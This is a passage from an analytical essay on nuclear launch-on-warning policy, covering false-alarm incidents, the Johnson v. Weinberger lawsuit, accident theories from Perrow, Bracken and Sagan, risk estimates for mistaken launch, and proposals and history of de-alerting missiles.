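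Garwin also calculated the risk that random signals would match the firing code. He found that even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, this risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning thought the calculation was correct but misleading, because it covered only one kind of accident. The proposal also relied on satellites alone, which meant abandoning the two-sensor rule.

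Garwin's scheme to arm the missiles in flight would have given American leaders more time. It would have moved the irreversible decision from the moment of launch to a later point, when officers might have discovered that the warning was false. Borning replied that the Soviet Union would detect 50 missiles coming towards it and might retaliate. Soviet officers would have had no obvious way of knowing that the warheads were unarmed.

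Schaefer and Borning both traced the pressure for early launch to the belief that missiles at fixed sites were essential and had to survive. Schaefer wanted the United States to stop trying to ensure their survival, since about two-thirds of its nuclear forces were on submarines and bombers. Others saw the same danger as a reason for new weapons. After the June 1980 alarms, The Economist called launch on warning madness and recommended the MX, a large missile that the Air Force then planned to move between many shelters.

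President Reagan decided to put the MX in fixed silos instead. In May 1983 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, told senators that those missiles would be vulnerable only if the United States rode out an attack before launching them. They refused to say whether the country was moving towards a policy of launch under attack.

### Johnson's lawsuit

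Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, tried to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. He decided to act when cruise missiles arrived in his home town, and he filed suit against Weinberger on 29 February 1984. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility advised him and endorsed the suit.

The complaint, as Neumann published it, defined launch-on-warning capability as any procedures that might launch nuclear missiles in retaliation after an electronic warning but before conclusive confirmation that hostilities had begun. Johnson's challenge to this capability covered only peacetime. He argued that the response time was too short for competent judgment by the president or the president's agents, so a computer error could start a war. He argued that the policy would therefore violate the Constitution by taking from Congress the power to declare war and depriving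 the president of command over the armed forces. He also based a claim on the United Nations Charter, which requires countries to settle disputes without endangering peace.

A district court dismissed the case on 18 July 1984 because it considered the complaint unsuitable for a court to decide, and Johnson appealed. At the appeal hearing, transcribed in the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer, John Penrose, defended the dismissal under the political question doctrine, which leaves some matters to Congress and the president. He said the issue was whether judges should be considering launch on warning at all, not whether it was the "dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He argued that the Constitution gave military and diplomatic affairs to the other two branches and that judges had no workable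 standard for deciding such a case.

One judge objected that the question was constitutional because only Congress can declare war. Penrose answered that presidents may commit forces to limited conflicts, and that a nuclear launch would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," the judge replied. The judges also questioned Johnson's side. One asked whether a president in 1940 would have had to convene Congress before ordering fighters to intercept foreign bombers, and suggested that the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack.

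Both sides based arguments on how short the warning would be. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that so short a warning transferred the president's judgment to a computer. Congress could fix part of the problem by approving the policy, she said, but it could not fix that transfer of judgment. Penrose argued that a missile from a submarine near Washington might arrive in three minutes, or perhaps soon in 90 seconds, and that the Constitution could not forbid the government to prepare a response. Warning times that short might justify preparing a quick response, but they also make it harder to believe that a president would decide whether to launch.

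The judges were also unsure whether the capability existed. Brisson first said that Johnson alleged it did, then called it "openly threatened and certainly possible", and finally said he might need to amend the complaint. The government did not resolve the question, though the option already existed. Borning quoted General Ellis of Strategic Air Command telling Congress that the United States had it and must maintain it.

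When Borning wrote, a second suit was pending in San Francisco. It alleged that the defense secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that the president's powers would pass to subordinates because the president would have no time to decide. This matched the actual plans better than the claim that a computer would decide. In 1988, Judge Beezer of the Ninth Circuit wrote an opinion on a California resident's challenge to launch on warning, and the policy survived.

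### From warning systems to weapons

Brisson told the judges that Johnson did not object to missile defence, because he was challenging only missiles fired in retaliation. Other critics thought defensive weapons would leave people even less time to decide.

In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend $600 million over five years on microelectronics and AI. According to Borning, DARPA had three military applications in mind: a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system. The battle-management system would monitor incoming information, suggest courses of action, distribute orders and compare events with what the planners had expected. Computers would thus help choose and carry out the response as well as detect the attack.

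Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published a critical assessment of the plan in 1984, and DARPA's director replied to it. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, later assessed the plan more favourably. Borning objected that a battle-management system would probably give useful answers only in situations that the experts who wrote its rules had anticipated.

Time pressure made this problem worse. Borning quoted a defence-industry manager who said that people could no longer combine reports from so many sources by hand, and that the work had to be fully automated. Borning accepted that there was a good reason to automate it, but as the data grew and the deadlines shortened, people would have less time to check the result. In 1980, officers compared what they were shown with direct sensor data. An officer who receives only one combined picture has to separate it into its sources before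 making that comparison.

The most extreme case was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Reagan proposed on 23 March 1983. Its first layer would attack Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. Borning wrote that it would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, which left national leaders almost no chance to make a decision. Zbigniew Brzezinski's lowest estimate for a president to respond to a nuclear attack was three minutes, about twice as long as the shield would have to act.

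Supporters could reply that firing an interceptor by mistake is far less serious than firing a nuclear missile by mistake. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who met the Pentagon's panel on the shield's computers in August 1985, recorded this view in Neumann's digest. He reported a comment that the lasers could not penetrate the atmosphere, so even an uncontrolled system could do no worse than hit a harmless rocket or satellite. A shield that protected the silos might also have given the president more time to decide, because the United States would have had less reason to launch its missiles early.

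Borning agreed that activating the shield by mistake would be less serious in itself than launching a missile by accident. But some of the proposed defences would have used nuclear explosions to power X-ray lasers, and others would have been launched from submarines, so Soviet officers might have mistaken them for an attack. He also expected the shield to be connected to the rest of the nuclear forces, so a false activation could set off alerts on both sides.

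The shield's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, suggested to Congress that important parts of the shield should operate automatically only during a crisis. That would prevent accidents in peacetime, but Borning thought a crisis was the worst time for a false activation. He likewise objected to switching on launch on warning only in a crisis, because leaders would begin to rely on a system they did not trust in peacetime just when they needed to be most careful.

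## Why can a false alarm spread faster than people can check it?

Borning's main fear was that several things would go wrong together in a crisis. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained how small faults combine into disasters. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The political scientist Paul Bracken had made a similar argument about nuclear forces in 1983.

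### Complexity and coupling

Perrow compared technologies by their interactive complexity and their coupling. Interactive complexity is how much a system's parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part quickly forces a change in another. A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can pause the work, substitute a part or do things in a different order. Tight coupling leaves little slack for stopping an error.

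Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, since a breach floods the valley at once, but engineers understand fairly well how dams fail. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine in unexpected ways, and the effects spread while operators are still working out what has gone wrong. Perrow called these failures normal accidents because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

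He doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds connections that can fail in new ways. Better management has limits too, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires drilled responses that start at once. SAC's duty officer faced both demands in June 1980, when sensor data contradicted the warning but instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of attack.

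### Two rival forces as one system

Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, called the move from loose to tight coupling the greatest single change in nuclear forces in 25 years. Conventional armies relied on loose coupling to survive, since it let a commander sacrifice one part of a force to save the rest. A nuclear force has less room for this because a single submarine near the coast might destroy much of the bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. Planners therefore prepare a central, prearranged reaction to every small threat, and an error can then travel through the same links as a real warning.

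Bracken's evidence was the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when a fault in Colorado led an aircraft to take off in Hawaii. He overstated the response in November 1979, writing that missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher alert. Brown's report to Carter contradicts this.

He was concerned about several faults occurring close together while forces were on alert. He did not expect a single fault to start a war, and thought this had become much less likely since the early 1960s because each new layer of warning had brought new checks. But going on alert removes some of the checks that slow reactions in peacetime, and it happens just when the sensors are sending headquarters more information than usual.

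Bracken also argued that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become one system. Each side's sensors could detect the other's alerts almost immediately, so the two sides could increase each other's alarm even if all the equipment worked properly. If American crews prepared their bombers to escape an attack, Soviet officers might mistake this for preparation to launch one and take precautions of their own. American sensors would detect those precautions, which would seem to confirm the original warning.

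Something like the first half of that loop happened in April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The US Navy tracked them with underwater listening devices. SAC raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft. The submarines soon returned to their normal patrol areas. The two forces were clearly reacting to each other, but this time the reaction calmed things down. Bracken thought this was possible because it was peacetime and only the bombers had moved. Soviet officers could see that American submarines in port were inactive.

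Bracken's example of the danger was 1914, when each European army's mobilisation led its rivals to mobilise. A review of his 1983 book in the New York Review of Books described how Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, to avoid giving Germany a reason to join in. The general in charge of mobilisation objected that a partial call-up would wreck the plans for a full one, and the Czar ordered full mobilisation. Those plans took two or three days to unfold, but the reviewer thought nuclear plans might take as little as 20 minutes.

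The comparison has limits, because historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered in 1914 and how much leaders chose war. Nuclear alerts are also easier to reverse than a mobilisation by rail, as SAC's crews showed when they shut down their engines. But nobody in Washington could promise that an American false alert would not trigger a Soviet one. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect a false alert and set off a chain reaction, an unnamed defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," according to the National Security Archive.

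### What counted as proof in a crisis

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, was more concerned with written procedures. He argued that safeguards weakened once launch under attack entered the war plan in the late 1970s. One such safeguard was the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

His most important finding, quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), was that NORAD gave equal weight to three sources when judging a warning: infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which is the general assessment of how likely an attack is. Positive indications from any two justified high confidence. In peacetime the intelligence would be negative, so NORAD needed positive indications from both satellites and radars. In a severe crisis the intelligence might already be positive, and a false alarm from a single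 sensor would then be enough to justify high confidence.

In a nuclear crisis, a broken sensor could have had the same effect as a detected missile. NORAD worried that saboteurs or jamming might disable its equipment before an attack, so during a crisis it would treat an unexplained outage as a positive indication of an attack.

These practices undermined the two-sensor rule, because intelligence that war is likely does not show whether a particular missile exists. Blair was describing Cold War practice, which may have changed. Russian procedures were similar in some respects, according to a study edited by Pavel Podvig that Barrett and colleagues also quote. In a crisis, Russian officers could send a missile-attack signal based on radar data alone, though they might apply stricter criteria and track the target for longer.

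### The links on 3 June 1980

The June alarms involved the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described, because the false warnings came from test messages that NORAD sent to make the system safer. Some links in the system then passed the error on, and others stopped it.

The error then met some links that carried it onward and some that stopped it.

| Link | Tight or slack? | Result on 3 June |
|---|---|---|
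| NORAD's transmitter to the other command posts | Tight: messages went out continuously and NORAD's staff had no display of them | False missile counts appeared at SAC and the Pentagon |
| SAC's screen to the bomber crews | Tight: the duty officer had to alert crews on any indication of attack | Crews got the order to start engines after about two minutes |
| Sensors to SAC | Slack: satellite and Pave Paws data arrived by a separate route | Officers could see that no sensor had detected a launch |
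| Engine start to take-off | Slack: take-off required another order | Crews shut down their engines |
| Threat assessment conference to airborne command posts | Tight: the conference itself set off precautions | The Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD had judged the data false |
| NORAD to the president | Slack: NORAD first had to express medium or high confidence | Carter did not join the call |

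The alarm reached the bombers about a minute before NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch. The Pacific aircraft, by contrast, took off even though the officers had finished checking, because the procedure tied take-off to the type of conference rather than to the evidence.

It seems unlikely that a slightly longer alarm would have led to a larger response. False numbers were still appearing 14 minutes after the first one, and the officers only became more certain that they were false. Bracken, however, thought that if the alarm had lasted a little longer, SAC would have launched nearly 100 bombers, and someone would have told Carter that he had 14 minutes to leave the White House and choose a response. A second fault would have been more dangerous than a longer alarm, especially if it had affected the sensors that SAC used for its check.

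### A test of two theories

Researchers at Berkeley who studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control were more optimistic than Perrow. Their high-reliability theory holds that people can run hazardous technology with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, provide backups, train staff thoroughly and learn from mistakes. The sharpest disagreement is over backups, which Perrow thought could add complexity and hide faults.

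Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Because both theories could explain that record, he looked for close calls and examined how the organisations had dealt with them.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The radar was watching Cuba because of the crisis, and its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded.

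Sagan also treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if political tension had been high or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. Such a coincidence was realistic, since a Soviet exercise had caused a threat assessment conference less than three months before the June alarms. Sagan thought that officials had learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, and that they had persuaded themselves the system was foolproof.

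The years after 1980 fit parts of both theories. Blair found that failures in the warning system continued but no longer set off alerts. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD figures that show no threat assessment conferences in 1981, 1982 or 1983. Adding slack to one link apparently stopped faults from spreading, as one would expect from Perrow's account of coupling. But the Air Force had also learned from its mistake, which high-reliability theory explains better.

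Some engineers find both theories unsatisfactory. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) describes systems theory, whose founders treated safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. Their standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in December 1999 because its software registered atmospheric turbulence as a landing and switched off the engines, as its specification required. In this view, the remedy is to write specifications that cover the conditions the system will meet, and accidents are less inevitable than Perrow suggested.

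### Objections to the accident theory

Half a century of satellite warning has passed without a mistaken nuclear launch. Marsh gave a reason to think this was more than luck. People evaluate the data at every step, and she complained that writers on accidental war ignored them. The computers that reported attacks were separate from those that controlled the missiles, and only people could connect the two. Yet one model she criticised, by Bernard Bereanu, assumed that a false alarm would automatically trigger an American launch, which would trigger the Soviet warning system and then a Soviet launch.

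This is a good answer to Bereanu but a weaker one to Bracken, who agreed that people were in control and that single faults were well guarded against. A clean record also says less about a rare event than it seems to. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without an accident would still be about 60%:

*0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61*

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman points out that engineers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that would lead to it, as they do for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. He warns that this is much harder for nuclear deterrence.

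A more damaging objection is that Perrow's theory is difficult to refute. An accident confirms it, and if there is no accident, a believer can say that one has not happened yet. Close calls do not settle the matter, because they can be read as near disasters or as evidence that safeguards work. Sagan partly answers this objection by examining whether backups caused trouble and whether organisations learned. The evidence on either question could have contradicted Perrow. The claim about coupling can also be tested in a modest way, by adding slack to a link and seeing whether errors still cross it. But the theory gives no accident rate, so it can explain why launch on warning is dangerous without showing whether to expect a mistaken launch in 20 years or in 20,000.

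### How often would alarms overlap or last too long?

Some simple arithmetic shows which quantities matter. The following figures are illustrations, not estimates of the risk of war.

Suppose there are 100 serious alarms a year, each takes 10 minutes to resolve, and they begin independently. Two alarms overlap if the second begins within 10 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes.

*100 × 100 × 10 ÷ 525,600 = 0.19 overlapping pairs a year*

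That is about one pair every five years. Doubling the number of alarms quadruples the number of overlaps, because the calculation multiplies the number of alarms by itself. According to Marsh, NORAD's conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. If each had lasted 10 minutes, there would have been 0.04 overlapping pairs a year at the 1977 rate and 1.2 at the 1983 rate. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not show that the equipment was getting worse. Most overlapping alarms would also not look like the same attack.

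The other danger is an alarm that nobody resolves before the deadline. Modellers often assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. The chance that an alarm outlasts the deadline is then:

*e^(−deadline ÷ mean resolution time)*

If officers took 2 minutes on average, they would miss a 10-minute deadline 0.7% of the time and a 5-minute deadline 8% of the time, so halving the deadline would make a miss 12 times as likely. If they took 3.5 minutes on average, they would miss the 10-minute deadline 6% of the time and the 5-minute deadline 24% of the time.

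The exponential assumption is convenient but not quite right, because it implies that an alarm that has already lasted 10 minutes is no closer to being resolved than a new one. Every false alarm of an attack ends when the predicted impact time passes and nothing explodes. Marsh called such extra time a possible "blessing in disguise", but it comes too late for a president who has to launch before impact.

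The least realistic assumption is that false alarms are independent. Even in peacetime, one fault at NORAD caused three false alarms in ten days, and each appeared at more than one command post. In a crisis, alarms have more shared causes, such as exercises, dispersals and each side's reactions to the other. A crisis also changes how officers interpret alarms.

Bracken's example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Hungary was in revolt and Britain and France were attacking Egypt. The American command in Europe heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey. Other reports described 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that these events might trigger NATO's operations plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

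Each report had an innocent explanation. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. But officers took the timing of the reports as evidence that they were connected. A model that multiplies small independent probabilities doesn't account for people linking the reports in this way.

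### Published estimates

Several researchers have quantified the danger, but they measured different things. Both Marsh and Barrett and his colleagues also define "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" more narrowly than most critics do. They use the first to mean acting on a warning from one type of sensor, and the second to mean waiting for warnings from two types.

Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences from 1978 to 1980 and averaged them over six years to get one serious false alarm a year. If a president launched on warning from one type of sensor, the average wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year, assuming the president believed every such alarm. For a rule requiring two types of sensor, she assumed that independent false alarms from a satellite and a radar would have to begin within 27 minutes of each other, and calculated an average wait of at least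 19,467 years. That much longer wait depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. Marsh also modelled only peacetime, and under the crisis rules Blair described, the second sensor would no longer be required.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD's data that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Even a small risk per alarm could produce that figure. At 200 alarms a year, a 30-day crisis would contain about 16. If each had a 4% chance of remaining unresolved past the deadline, the chance that at least one would do so is about half.

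But an unresolved alarm leads to war only if a leader decides to launch. Marsh had criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for treating retaliation as automatic after the deadline, and for counting routine evaluations of possible threats as false alarms. Linn Sennott's later essay, *Overlapping False Alarms*, like the 1986 article, treated a warning that officers could not resolve during a crisis as equivalent to a much more serious one. This matches Blair's account of NORAD's rule about outages.

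*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, presents the most complete model. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead the United States or Russia to launch by mistake, which was run 10,000 times with different inputs. In the model, alarms arrived at random at the rates NORAD recorded from 1977 to 1983, and the time needed to resolve them followed an exponential distribution with a mean of between 1 and 6 minutes. The most likely crisis rate used as an input was one in 50 years, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days.

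| Model | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, one type of sensor | Average wait for an accidental war in peacetime | At least 1 year |
| Marsh, two types of sensor | The same | At least 19,467 years |
| Wallace and colleagues | Chance of a severe enough false alarm in a lengthy crisis | About 50% |
| Barrett and colleagues, calm and crisis | Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Mean 2%, median 0.9%, 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
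| Barrett and colleagues, crisis only | The same | Mean 1%, median 0.3%, 90% range 0.001% to 5% |

The widths of the last two ranges are more informative than the averages, because nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch after a convincing false alarm. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For calm periods, they had one case, from 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a warning and Russian leaders did not retaliate. From that single case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three, which seems very high for peacetime. If the true figure were one in 30, the calm-period risk would be a tenth as large.

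The historical record narrows the range a little. At the top of the range, 7% a year, the chance of 50 years without a mistaken launch would be about 3%, so that estimate looks too high. At the median, 0.9% a year, the chance would be 64%, so the record cannot rule out the median or anything below it.

The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting war. Barrett and colleagues used it to test the effect of keeping missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. They kept the number of false alarms the same and changed only the time available to resolve them. The median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country moved its submarines, and to 0.3% if both did.

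## Can taking missiles off alert give leaders more time?

Keeping submarines far from the coast would only postpone the deadline for a decision. Most critics of launch on warning have proposed removing the deadline instead, so that no leader has to decide before the warheads land. A government can do this by changing its war plans while keeping its missiles ready to fire. It can also alter the missiles so that crews need hours or weeks to launch them, which is called de-alerting.

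### Changing the plans or the missiles

In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, David Wright (2015), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group, argued that the United States keeps missiles on alert because its war plans contain options to launch on warning. He said the president could simply remove those options, and he wanted Barack Obama to do so. According to Science for Peace, a Canadian group, ending launch on warning needs no verification. That seems right, because a country that gives up the policy is less likely to act on its own false alarms, whether or not its rivals believe it has done so.

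But a president could reverse the decision during an alarm, since the missiles would still be ready. Changing the plans would also do little to prevent an unauthorised launch. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, cited a CIA warning that some Russian submarine crews might be able to fire their missiles without codes from Moscow.

De-alerting addresses both problems because nobody could fire the missiles quickly, whoever gave the order. If a launch takes 24 hours, a leader cannot launch before the warheads land, so they have no reason to decide before then, and by that time they will know whether the attack is real. De-alerting gives leaders more time to decide, even though subtracting 24 hours in the time budget for launch on warning leaves a large negative number.

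### Ways to slow a launch

Blair, the former launch officer, and his two Princeton colleagues described methods for taking each type of missile off alert, but estimated the delay for only some of them.

| Method | Delay before launch | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pin open the safety switches that let a silo missile's engines ignite | Crews have to enter every silo and remove the pins | Random inspections |
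| Disable the mechanism that opens the silo lid | Crews need heavy equipment, such as a large crane | Random inspections |
| Remove the battery for the guidance system, or fit a flat cover in place of the nose cone | Crews have to refit the part | Random inspections; electronic seals could show whether anyone had replaced a part |
| Remove the warheads and store them | Weeks | Satellites can observe the work, and inspectors can confirm it |
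| Disable truck-mounted launchers | At least some hours | Random inspections |
| Keep submarines at sea on a lower level of alert | About 18 hours | Very difficult |
| Remove the guidance systems from submarine missiles and store them on board | More than 18 hours | Very difficult |

Taking American submarines off alert could have required only a small change. In 1997 about half of those at sea were travelling to their launch areas on "modified alert", and their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare the missiles, including removing flood plates from the launch tubes. Most submarines could have stayed in that condition throughout a patrol. Russian crews could not remove guidance systems at sea because they could not reach the missiles from inside the submarine.

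Removing warheads adds the longest delay and is easiest to verify, so American officials preferred it for Russian missiles. Russian experts objected that they lacked enough storage for the warheads, and instead considered measures involving the silo lids, batteries and nose cones.

### The 1991 stand-down

The largest de-alerting took only a few days. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow left the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff for three days. At the end of September, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off the alert they had kept for decades, and crews unloaded the planes' nuclear weapons. He also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on 10 submarines off alert. Maintenance crews disabled the Minuteman IIs by pinning their safety switches open.

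A week later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated. He also promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and his rail-mounted missiles in their garrisons. Both leaders acted without first negotiating a treaty on alert levels.

Bush's order was easier to give because the United States already planned to scrap the missiles under the START I arms treaty. Gorbachev's order kept Soviet rail missiles in garrison, where they were easy to find, although they had been designed to hide along a vast rail network. Blair and colleagues listed them among the vulnerable weapons that gave Russia a reason to launch on warning. A de-alerting measure can therefore increase the pressure to launch early if it keeps weapons where an enemy can destroy them.

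Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this added almost no delay to a launch. Crews could reload the target coordinates within seconds. A Russian missile launched without a programmed target would have automatically switched back to its wartime target.

### The Norwegian rocket and the 1997 plan

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. A missile from an American submarine in those waters could have hit Moscow with eight warheads within 15 minutes, so the crews immediately told their superiors. When the rocket's stages separated, they looked like several missiles. Yeltsin consulted his advisers by telephone with his nuclear briefcase activated, its first use in an emergency.

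After about eight minutes, officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American probe for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

Blair and colleagues wrote that the officers finished only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. If Pavel Podvig is right to doubt that Russia planned to launch on warning, that deadline was less firm than it sounds. Relations with Washington were also fairly good at the time, which made an attack seem less likely. The incident better supports the claim that a harmless event can use up most of the available minutes than the claim that Yeltsin nearly started a war.

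The article also contained a fictional timeline in which Yeltsin ordered a launch. American satellites and radars detected the Russian missiles, and the American president fired back before the first warhead destroyed Washington. The two-sensor rule could not help the president because the attack was real by the time American officers checked it, so American safeguards cannot protect the United States from a Russian mistake.

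Blair and colleagues therefore wanted to give Russia less reason to hurry. They proposed that the United States act first by storing the warheads that most threatened Russian silos and command posts and disabling its Minuteman III missiles with safety pins. Submarines at sea would need at least 24 hours to prepare for launch, and most would stay out of range of Russian targets. Russia would respond by removing or immobilising many of its own missiles. Blair and colleagues thought the two countries could finish most of this within a year or two.

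They also predicted that treaty cuts would reduce each side to about 2,000 long-range warheads by 2007, but that half of those might still be ready to launch within minutes if nobody changed the alert levels. That prediction was close to correct. Von Hippel estimated that about 1,000 on each side were ready to launch in 2012, and Wright (2017), in *We've Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*, put the number at about 900.

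### From Global Zero to the United Nations

The campaign gained support from people who had run the nuclear forces. General George Lee Butler, who had advised Bush on the 1991 stand-down, and former senator Sam Nunn supported de-alerting in the 1990s. William Perry had criticised launch on warning after leaving the Pentagon in 1981 and later became defense secretary. In a memoir quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, he called for an end to "prompt-launch status" everywhere. He thought short decision times were arguably necessary in the Cold War but no longer were.

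In 2015 a commission organised by Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, called for the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning at once and to begin taking their missiles off alert in phases. Its chairman was James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces. According to The Simons Foundation's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts*, the commission also proposed a later agreement under which every nuclear-armed country would avoid high alert. Editorial boards at the New York Times, the Washington Post and Scientific American supported taking American missiles off alert.

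Countries without nuclear weapons pressed for the same change through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De-alerting was among the "thirteen practical steps" that the treaty's members adopted in 2000, and again in their 2010 action plan, according to a conference paper in the United Nations library. In another paper (United Nations, 2015), the sponsors asked nuclear-armed members to report annually on how ready their weapons were. Members could not agree on a final document at that year's conference.

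The UN General Assembly also used to vote, usually every second year, on a resolution about decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons, but that series has lapsed. The resolution appears in neither the United Nations' *List of draft proposals at the 77th session* (2022) nor Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024).

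The closest remaining text is India's broader resolution, "Reducing nuclear danger", which includes a call for de-alerting. The General Assembly adopted it in 2024 by 124 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions. In committee, 120 countries voted for it that year, the same number as in 2022. The votes show what most countries want, but General Assembly resolutions do not oblige governments to take missiles off alert.

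### One false alarm, with and without a delay

Wright raises the possibility that the command posts' links to the sensors could have been down when the test data of November 1979 arrived. In peacetime, officers would probably have refused to confirm the attack. In a severe crisis, though, an unexplained loss of the sensors could itself have counted as evidence of an attack under the NORAD rules Blair described.

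Assume also that the supposed missiles were land-based, with a flight time of 30 minutes, and that the links stayed down. Sending an order and launching the Minuteman missiles takes seven minutes, so the president's deadline for an early launch would be:

*30 − 7 = 23 minutes after the supposed attack began*

| Minutes | Missiles ready to fire | Missiles that need 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | The president has to launch the silo missiles or risk losing them | The president can wait or order crews to start preparing the missiles |
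| 30 | No warheads land, but any missiles the president launched are on their way | No warheads land, and the president can stop any preparations |

If the president had ordered preparations at minute 23, the crews would still have needed 23 hours and 53 minutes to finish them when the alarm proved false. A one-hour delay would also have prevented this mistake. The other 23 hours make a surprise attack harder to prepare and give leaders time to talk to each other.

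With missiles ready to fire, the president could still wait and rely on submarines, but would have to decide before knowing whether the attack was real. If the president launched, the Russian leader would face a real attack and could either fire back before the warheads landed or wait until they had landed.

With the 24-hour delay, the president could move to safety, disperse the bombers and call Moscow. Russia might detect the bombers moving, but it would have no missile attack to respond to. It could wait for an explanation or begin preparing its own missiles.

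If the attack were real, the delay would probably mean the United States lost most of its silo missiles, and perhaps its president. A successor could still order submarines to retaliate, but under the 1997 plan their crews would need about a day to prepare. The launch order would also have to reach them after an attack on Washington and the radio stations. Global Zero recognised this problem in a later proposal. According to The Simons Foundation's *An Alternative U.S. Nuclear Posture Review*, the group wanted to phase out Minuteman III missiles and rely on five submarines, but also to strengthen command and communications networks.

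### Silos and submarines

Supporters of keeping missiles on alert have long worried that silos are vulnerable to a first strike. They also argue that weapons that survived one but could not fire promptly might be destroyed in a second. *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (Deaile and Mauroni, 2015) accused the Global Zero commission of missing the strategic importance of having forces on alert.

Wright answered that even if Russia destroyed all 450 of the land-based missiles the United States had at the time, the United States could still retaliate with about 1,050 warheads on submarines. With the land-based missiles intact, it could use about 1,500 in total. He thought it absurd that Russia would be deterred by 1,500 warheads but not by 1,050. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, likewise argued that enough American and Russian weapons would survive even a massive attack to allow a devastating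 response.

Both sides may be right about what their preferred forces could do. Several hundred warheads could destroy Russia's cities, but planners also wanted to destroy Russia's nuclear bases and other military targets. Blair and colleagues observed that this requirement was almost as demanding as a first strike. A government has to give up some of those targets before it can treat submarines as a full replacement for silos.

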